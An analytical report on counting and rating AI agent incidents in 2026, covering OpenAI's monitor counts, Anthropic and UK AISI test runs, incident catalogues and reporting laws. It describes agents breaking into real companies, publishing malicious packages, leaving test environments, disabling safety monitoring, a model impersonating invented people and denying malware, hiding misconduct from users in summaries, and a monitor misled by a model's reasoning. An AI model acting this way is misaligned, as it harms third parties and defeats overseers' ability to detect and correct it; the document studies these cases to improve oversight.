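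None of the incidents with a known date falls within the five months of the March count. The earliest entry on the agents' message board dates from 12 May. An OpenAI employee told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while", but the remark includes no dates. US senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted it in a letter asking the company for a full list of incidents. The public evidence therefore fits an accurate count for internal coding better than a count that missed many severe incidents. The count may still have missed a few, especially since months can pass before anyone discovers an incident that the monitor overlooked.

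OpenAI could test this by running its current monitor on a random sample of the runs it counted in March. If the monitor found no severe incidents in a million of those runs, that would rule out rates above 3 in a million, assuming it misses nothing. The moderate cases would be more informative because there are more of them. At one alert per 10,000 runs, the old monitor would have raised about 100 alerts in such a sample. If the new monitor confirmed those 100 and found 50 more real cases, the old monitor's chance of detecting a moderate incident would be at most about two-thirds.

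### Why an early rate may not carry forward

The March record is evidence about OpenAI's newer models only if they behave like the earlier ones. When OpenAI published the March figures, its monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. By October, its coding agents were running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both already available to the public, as Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes.

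OpenAI's experience with the long-running model suggests that a low incident rate among models that give up easily may not predict the rate for more persistent ones. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one kept trying for an hour until it found a way to publish its results.

Longer tasks also change what a rate per run means. Suppose an incident occurs at most three times in a billion actions. The rate is then at most 3 in 10 million runs if each run has 100 actions, but at most 3 in a million if each has 1,000, even though each action is just as safe. Comparisons over time would need the number of actions or hours in each run as well as the number of runs.

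Permissions matter because an agent without internet access can't reach a government portal. OpenAI acknowledged that some models in its review had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked ideal restrictions. If agents are given wider permissions after a good record under narrow ones, that record comes from conditions that no longer apply.

Using agents more can change the rate of incidents as well as the number. OpenAI intended its agents in the July evaluations to work separately, but they shared a software service that let them leave each other messages. Some then ran experiments that helped the group but put their own tasks at risk. A million runs by isolated agents would provide no evidence about this kind of cooperation, because it requires many agents active at once.

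How hard a company looks for incidents also changes. Before July, OpenAI was not searching 50 petabytes of old records for unauthorised activity. The number of known incidents rose once it began, but some, such as the Medicare case, had happened months earlier. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in September, even if agents had misbehaved at the same rate since the spring. Dating each incident by when it happened would correct part of this error, but a fair comparison would also need an equally thorough search of the earlier months.

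OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring now also covers the kind of activity that led to the Hugging Face attack, so future alert counts may rise even if agents become safer. OpenAI would have to report alerts from internal coding separately to make a new count comparable with the March one.

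Outside evaluators may supply some of the missing information about detection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether the company's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. If either organisation plants incidents and publishes how many the monitors catch, readers will be able to estimate how many incidents the monitors could have missed the next time OpenAI reports none.

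## Two counts of agents reaching real systems: Anthropic's 141,006 runs and the UK AI Security Institute's 122

Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, two other organisations reported that agents had acted against real systems during tests, and both gave the total number of runs. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or one in 23,501. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found ten among 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 appears in both records.

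### Three incidents in six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of tests that measure how well the company's Claude models can hack. The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had left it with access, and it broke into the systems of three real organisations.

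In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In one of those runs, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

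Anthropic's 141,006 runs included three incidents, or one per 47,002 runs. Those incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501. If the 15 systems that ran the package belonged to 15 different companies, Claude affected 17 outside parties, or one for every 8,294 runs. The number of runs involved measures how often a test goes wrong, the number of incidents is how many separate failures there were to investigate, and the number of outside parties comes closest to measuring the harm.

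The exact 95% interval for three events runs from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. The formula assumes independent events, so applying it to the six runs would make the interval too narrow, from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Four of the six runs used the same exercise and hit the same company. If Irregular had picked a different name for the fictional target, probably none of the four would have hit it. The runs may also have left traces for one another. In the company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

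The incidents themselves share causes, so there may be fewer independent faults than incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route as the research model. Irregular had built all the exercises involved.

One way to deal with such clusters is to count exercises instead of runs. Suppose the 141,006 runs came from 141 exercises, each run about 1,000 times. Three of the 141 exercises would then have led to an incident, a rate of 2.1%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 6%. A developer about to commission a new exercise would learn more from this rate than from the rate per run, because repeating a sound exercise another 10,000 times gives little evidence about whether the next one will have a fault.

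Small numbers can also mislead us about how models behave. In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. It later restarted that research model many times from the point where it had stopped. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays, so the original stop was an unusual outcome.

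### How many runs had a way out

Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Neither the July post nor the September assessment gives the number in which an open route to the internet existed. Unless an agent can break out of a sealed environment, it can't attack an outside company however reckless it is. Sealed runs therefore lower the overall rate without providing much evidence about the agent. The relationship is

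rate per run = P(open route) × P(intrusion, if a route is open).

The table shows how much the second factor depends on the missing number. It uses the six runs found in July.

| Runs with an open route to the internet | Share of those runs with an intrusion |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6% |

If only 73 runs had an open route, the share would be 8.2%, the same as in the Institute's tests. The true number of such runs may be much larger, but a difference in internet access could explain the entire gap between the two records, even if the agents behaved the same way.

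In at least three of the four incidents, the agent not only had an open route but had also failed to crack its assigned target or could no longer reach it. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. It then tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. The model went on to break into someone else's system, and over the whole run it tried to give up seven more times. The incident rate would be even higher among runs that met both conditions than among all runs with an open route.

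Instructions also affect what the models do, and Anthropic measured this effect. It replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 discovered the real company, changing one detail at a time. With no change, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the site prohibiting access lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access lowered the rate to zero. In a similar test, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

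These percentages come from replays of single transcripts, so they can't be applied to other tasks. But they do show that one sentence in a prompt can change the rate from most runs to none. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. If Anthropic adds that sentence to every exercise, the rate from the old runs will no longer describe the new ones.

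The 141,006 runs may also mix very different models and tasks. Anthropic began testing hacking ability in February 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much weaker model than Mythos 5. Casar (2026), a US congressman who had asked Anthropic for details, complained in September that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the figure covers. If 90% of the runs used models too weak to carry out such an attack, the rate among the remaining runs would be ten times the overall rate.

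The runs that went wrong were also long, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work each, and a rate per run doesn't account for their length.

### Incidents that nobody noticed for months

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. But Anthropic did not learn that Claude had written the package until it read its own transcripts, months into a testing programme that nobody was watching closely.

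Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A 1% sample of runs would have had a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven now known to have gone wrong, and a 10% sample would have had a 52% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the check would still have had to detect the problem.

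The July review missed the January incident because the AI agent that searched the transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to look into the incidents. SecurityWeek calls it a separate batch, but Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether those runs were among the 141,006. If they barely change the total, four incidents give a rate of about one in 35,000 runs, well within the interval calculated from three.

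The missed incident matters more as evidence of how reliably the first review detected incidents. That review found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its detection probability runs from 19% to 99%. The 75% estimate is, if anything, too high, because it leaves out any incidents that every search has missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but by itself it shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of incidents like these. The test was also easy, because the people who designed the search already knew about all four. The result doesn't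 cover less serious out-of-scope actions.

Using Claude as the reviewer also calls for caution because an agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which could read this reasoning, accepted it. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. The reviewer in the larger search did find this incident, but it might have made the same mistake in a case that nobody knows about.

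The larger search also shows how easily a denominator can be inflated. The same four incidents in 481 million transcripts come to one in 120 million, about 3,400 times lower than one in 35,000. The extra transcripts came from training, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents, and Anthropic deliberately included many in which an intrusion was unlikely. Anthropic has not presented one in 120 million as a rate, and others should not present it as one either.

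The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. Other organisations' clean records therefore deserve less weight. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Without the number of runs and some measure of what the scan can detect, this result does not put an upper bound on how often such hacking occurs. Others did find cases once the subject was getting attention. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation reported more on the day that the Institute published its count.

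METR's independent review of Anthropic's incidents could settle some of these questions. The agreement Anthropic announced in September covers an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could count the runs that had an open route to the internet, or check a random sample of the runs that Anthropic's searches had cleared.

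### Ten runs out of 122

Unlike Anthropic, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts between them. To see what the models could do at their best, AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

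In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and posted a supposedly independent review under another false name.

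Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The rate differed widely between models. One of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Upper bound 6.6% |

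AISI's overall rate depends on how many times it ran each model, even if each model's behavior stays the same. If all seven models had made the same number of attempts, the overall rate would have been 3.4%. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it would have been 21%.

The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. A count of independent decisions to leave the exercise would be lower than ten, though the report doesn't give enough detail for an exact figure.

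Anthropic also counted only successful intrusions, while AISI counted attempts, most of which failed. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's count might be zero. In the closest case, a suspicious member of the public ran the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The case appears in a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. If that case doesn't count, zero intrusions in 122 runs give an upper bound of 2.4% on the intrusion rate. Anthropic's figure would presumably rise if it included failed attempts. Its August post mentions that models exploited various faults in its own test environments without compromising anything outside them, but gives no number.

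AISI probably missed little within the 122 runs, because its specialists could examine all of them by hand as well as with software, which would be impossible with 141,006. The first alert depended more on luck, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that behaved the same way without using Tor might have gone unnoticed.

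The alert is also why these 122 runs were counted. Like OpenAI's July runs, they attracted attention because something went wrong, so their incident rate is probably higher than that of the tests around them. AISI said it was auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour. If it examined 1,000 comparable runs and found none, the combined rate would fall from 8.2% to 0.9%.

A faulty prompt made misbehaviour more likely in some of the runs by leading agents to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within its intended limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went outside the exercise even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. It also says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

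### Mythos 5 at 0%, 21% and 82%

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations to test how its models would behave in similar situations. The simulations and the two real records together give five results for Mythos 5.

| Setting | What counted | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's past tests, internet open by mistake | Intrusion into a real organisation | One incident, with the number of Mythos 5 runs unpublished |
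| AISI's ranges, internet open on purpose | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| Simulated hacking task, with the only solution out of scope | Severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person | 82% |
| Simulated coding tasks that require probing or crossing a boundary | Attempt to leave the test environment | About 60% |
| Simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% |

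The 82% comes from a test in which another AI system invents the environment and tries to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic expects it to be higher than the rate in a fixed environment. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke such behaviour occur in real use. The same test gave 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same kind of pressure, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage. Anthropic still has reservations about using these results to rank models closely.

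In every simulated run with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. That isn't a reason to dismiss the simulated rates, because Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion on the real internet, where it was wrong. When Anthropic showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real. An agent that attacks only what it believes is simulated can therefore still harm real systems.

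The 0% for the Hugging Face simulation is no more general than the 82%, because it applies to one chain of attack with deliberately simple steps. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the simulation can at least produce different results for different models.

### Weighting the rates instead of averaging them

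Anthropic and AISI measured similar behaviour, but neither averaging their rates nor pooling their runs gives the rate for a real population of agents, because no population has the mix of tests that either method implies. Averaging Anthropic's 0.004% and AISI's 8.2% gives each organisation equal weight and produces 4.1%, or one run in 24. Pooling gives each run equal weight, so there are 1,156 of Anthropic's runs for each of AISI's, and the result is 16 bad runs in 141,128, or about one in 8,800. The two results differ by a factor of more than 360.

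An average is meaningful when its weights match the work that agents will do. If an operator knows what share of its runs falls under each set of conditions, it can multiply each share by the rate under those conditions and add the results. Suppose that one run in 10,000 has open internet access and a task the agent can't complete by permitted means, that the agent acts out of scope in 8.2% of those runs, and that it never does so in other runs. The overall rate is then one in about 122,000 runs. If the operator gives more agents internet access and the share rises to one in 100, the overall rate rises to one in about 1,220.

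The 8.2% is the weak point because it comes from agents that had been told to hack and whose classifiers were off. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it tested. Another safeguard, which stops dangerous actions by its coding agent, would have blocked two. But with only three transcripts, even blocking all three is compatible with a safeguard that works only 37% of the time.

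In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 also tried to leave its test environment about 60% of the time on software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks, which suggests that the tendency extends beyond hacking. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave in the same tests, so one model's rate is a poor estimate of the other's.

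## Incident catalogues and mandatory reports: counts without exposure

Public catalogues collect incidents from many developers, companies and users, so they cover much more than one developer's review of its own agents. But they don't record how many agent runs those incidents were drawn from, and the incident reports required by law in the EU, California and New York don't have to include that number either.

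### What the catalogues contain

Two well-known catalogues cover AI in general. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and from experts, and groups reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news articles instead, and includes potential dangers as well as actual harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) kept only the OECD monitor's reports of actual harm and merged them with the AI Incident Database and a third database. It counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor.

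The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type and severity. About half of the incidents were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Only 2% happened before deployment, whereas the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases of summer 2026 were in training or being tested. A rise in the database's total is therefore poor evidence about agents acting out of scope. The severity ratings are uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot with ten incidents in which two human experts' agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

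*The Agent Incident Registry* is closer to the subject because it covers only agents and similar autonomous systems. Its compilers work for a company that sells agent-security products. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories and court records, and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a source they could open and a quotation that established the event, and they set aside 52 leads that had neither. A single record can cover one deleted database or an attack campaign with thousands of victims.

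| How the case became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm, but this share depends mainly on how much researchers publish. If they published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 27% even if agents caused just as much harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Without that site's records, the share of this group involving actual harm rises from 24% to 31%.

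The mix of sources can also create a false link between autonomy and harm. Within the same group, 8% of the records about assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 92% of the assistant records came from vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations, while only 44% of the records about fully autonomous systems did. When the compilers adjusted the whole catalogue for such differences, the shares involving harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. They state that no count in the registry estimates incidence, prevalence, the risk from a particular vendor or how well controls work.

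METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller list of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models that developers had shared with it. Another 21 came from Anthropic's public system cards, which describe new models and their test results, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies contributed the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share of the list is only weak evidence that its agents misbehave more, because METR can find more cases from a developer that publishes detailed accounts of its failures.

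METR also chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they were interesting. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. So although the number of runs in those tests should be available, dividing 18 by it would give too low a rate.

### How an event becomes an entry

Reporting was a single step in the equation at the start, but for a public catalogue it helps to divide it into four. Someone has to record the event in a form that survives, someone who knows about it has to disclose it, the catalogue's editors or search tools have to capture it, and it has to fall within the catalogue's scope. The table shows how many of 10,000 hypothetical out-of-scope actions would remain after each of the six filters, using invented percentages.

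| Filter | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution to an agent | 60% | 3,000 |
| Recording | 50% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 150 |
| Capture | 50% | 75 |
| Scope | 80% | 60 |

Only 60 of the 10,000 events, or 0.6%, reach the catalogue. This can happen even if no single filter is very strict. Someone who sees only the 60 entries can't tell whether they came from 10,000 events or 1,000.

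The filters also change the mix of events in the catalogue. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 events are severe and each has a 20% chance of reaching the catalogue, while the other 9,900 are minor and each has a 0.1% chance. The catalogue will then contain about 20 severe events and ten minor ones. About two-thirds of its entries will be severe, compared with 1% of the events that occurred.

An agent's own behaviour can also affect which incidents are counted. In METR's 44 cases, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is true of the 44, but an agent that successfully erased its traces would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases. If the 44 were a random sample of all such incidents, the rule of three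 would put the share with erased evidence at no more than about 7%, but they are not a random sample, so the list gives no upper limit on that share.

The 115 duplicates in the registry can't show how many incidents it missed, because its 17 kinds of source are not independent, unlike the two searches a company can run for its own agents. A news outlet, a database and a court record may all depend on one disclosure, and none of them will contain an incident that a company didn't disclose.

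### Why counts rise with attention

The number of new entries in a year is

entries = runs × events per run × share of events that pass all filters.

Media attention raises the last factor. Journalists look for more cases, companies expect outsiders to expose what they don't disclose, and editors receive more submissions. If disclosure in the example rises from 10% to 20% and capture from 50% to 75%, the same 10,000 events produce 180 entries instead of 60. A chart of the entries would appear to show incidents tripling even though neither the agents nor their use had changed.

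Press coverage can greatly inflate an incident count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

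Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. If a database captures 1% of incidents in both years and its entries double, then incidents have doubled too. For agents in 2026, though, the bias was probably not constant. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and outside researchers found more cases in September.

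### Two attempts to add a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For agents, the question might be how many runs with internet access include an out-of-scope action each quarter. The analyst then uses direct measurements if they exist, combines partial sources if they don't, and turns to experts as a last resort. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Anthropic's and AISI's rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, so an analyst who took them as the ends of a plausible range would have to decline.

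Their main example is again chatbots and self-harm in the US. To estimate exposure, they combined ChatGPT's user count, its market share and OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio of 2025 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
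| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

According to the estimates, total harm from chatbots rose but harm per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues class this as "mitigating", with medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, 59% of their simulations gave this result, 10% showed rising harm per conversation, and the rest were unclear. Someone who looked only at the database, without the exposure estimates, would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

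The estimate of harm, however, is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's test results, so the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from those results. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately challenging conversations, so the share of undesired responses in ordinary use may have been much lower in both years. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend, partly because attackers don't report how often they try.

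Insurers need rates to set prices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for AI insurance by insurers, academics and employees of AI developers. They construct a ratio of incidents to usage for the most capable models, combining several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of usage. They also recalculate the ratio with one or two series left out to check how much it depends on particular series.

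Such a ratio can show whether incidents are rising or falling relative to usage, but not the rate per run, and changes in reporting can make a rise look like a fall or the reverse. Suppose both indices start at 100, and a year later the incident index is at 300 and the usage index at 400. The ratio has fallen by a quarter. If press coverage doubled the share of incidents that became public, the true ratio fell by more than 60%. If companies became more secretive and the share halved, the true ratio rose by half. Leaving out one series at a time won't reveal this error if all the incident series depend on the same publicity.

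Usage is also hard to measure. Enterprise spending on these models more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, but spending is a poor measure of the number of runs. If the price of a run halved while spending quadrupled, the number of runs rose eightfold. An index of all usage would also include chatbots, so it could rise quickly while the use of agents with access to sensitive systems barely changed.

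They recommend that insurers pool incident records and work with model developers to track how much each customer uses AI. This could eventually produce better data, because an insurer would have both claims and exposure for the same companies. Claims would still leave out near misses, losses too small to claim for and incidents the customer never noticed.

### What the law requires companies to report

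Legal duties could make disclosure depend less on what companies choose to publish. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the EU and US rules with OpenAI's voluntary framework of September 2026.

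| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | No |
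| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from compromised model weights; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | Only some cases of deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Some, if they show a higher risk of catastrophe |
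| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI considers useful to disclose | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | The public | Yes |

None of these rules requires a company to report its number of runs, users or any other measure of exposure. Even if every company complied, the authorities could count incidents but not calculate their rate. A year without reports would not give an upper bound on the rate either, because the rule of three requires the number of runs.

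The legal thresholds exclude most of the events that would help estimate a rate for agents. Anthropic's agents broke into four organisations' systems without killing or injuring anyone, so California's loss-of-control rule would probably not have applied. The state also has a rule for models that deceive their developer to get around controls or monitoring, but it applies only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that removes its monitor and denies having done so might qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

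In the EU, reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports about the most capable models go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, so national authorities are unlikely to receive many reports before the rules apply.

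California will publish an annual summary from 2027, but the law requires the state to anonymise and aggregate the information. This protects the companies that report but prevents outsiders from matching a company's incidents to its usage. If the summary listed five incidents, readers wouldn't know whether they came from one developer with a billion runs or five with a million each.

Lower thresholds would bring in more near misses, but companies may resist reporting them to an authority that can fine them. Wei and Heim studied nine industries with established reporting systems and found that few systems served both learning and accountability. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The same incident could then appear in both, so anyone adding the two counts would need to remove duplicates first.

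### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* goes beyond the legal minimum by covering unwanted behaviour that caused no harm. It appeared on 16 September 2026 with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

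Complex cases have no deadline, including those with the greatest effect on outsiders. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case. The first six reports, which cover cases from before the framework existed, took much longer to publish than the new targets allow. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for at least three of them, 114 days before publication. One incident dates from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

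OpenAI warns that the six reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. They are also not a full list of known cases (IANS, *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*). A count of future reports will be even harder to interpret because OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). An agent's first unauthorised upload to a public website would therefore deserve a report, but later uploads of the same kind might not, so the number of reports could fall while the behaviour becomes more common.

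One of the six reports contains rates. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model sometimes wrote instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct from users into the summaries it uses to continue long tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries, compared with 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra. These rates are more useful than the count of six reports because they account for how many summaries each model wrote. However, they cover training instead of ordinary use, and the eightfold fall could partly reflect GPT-6 Astra hiding such instructions better. Readers could calculate the uncertainty if OpenAI published the number of summaries and the monitor's detection probability.

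OpenAI reported 27 affected summaries and described the behaviour as extremely rare, without giving the total number of summaries. The rate would be about 1 in 370 if the 27 came from 10,000 summaries, and about 1 in 370,000 if they came from 10 million.

### What company filings leave out

US-listed companies already have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these disclosures cover the harms in incident databases. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings before and after the event.

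The study matched incidents to company filings by type of risk, using 24 categories. In 845 cases (44%), the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. In 950 cases (50%), it disclosed it neither before nor after. In another 99, the company disclosed it only afterwards, and in seven it dropped it from its next filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable information.

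This test is generous because it counts a general warning that AI can produce harmful output as a match. Almost half of the valid matches were based on a general statement about the company's AI. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, or at most 38.

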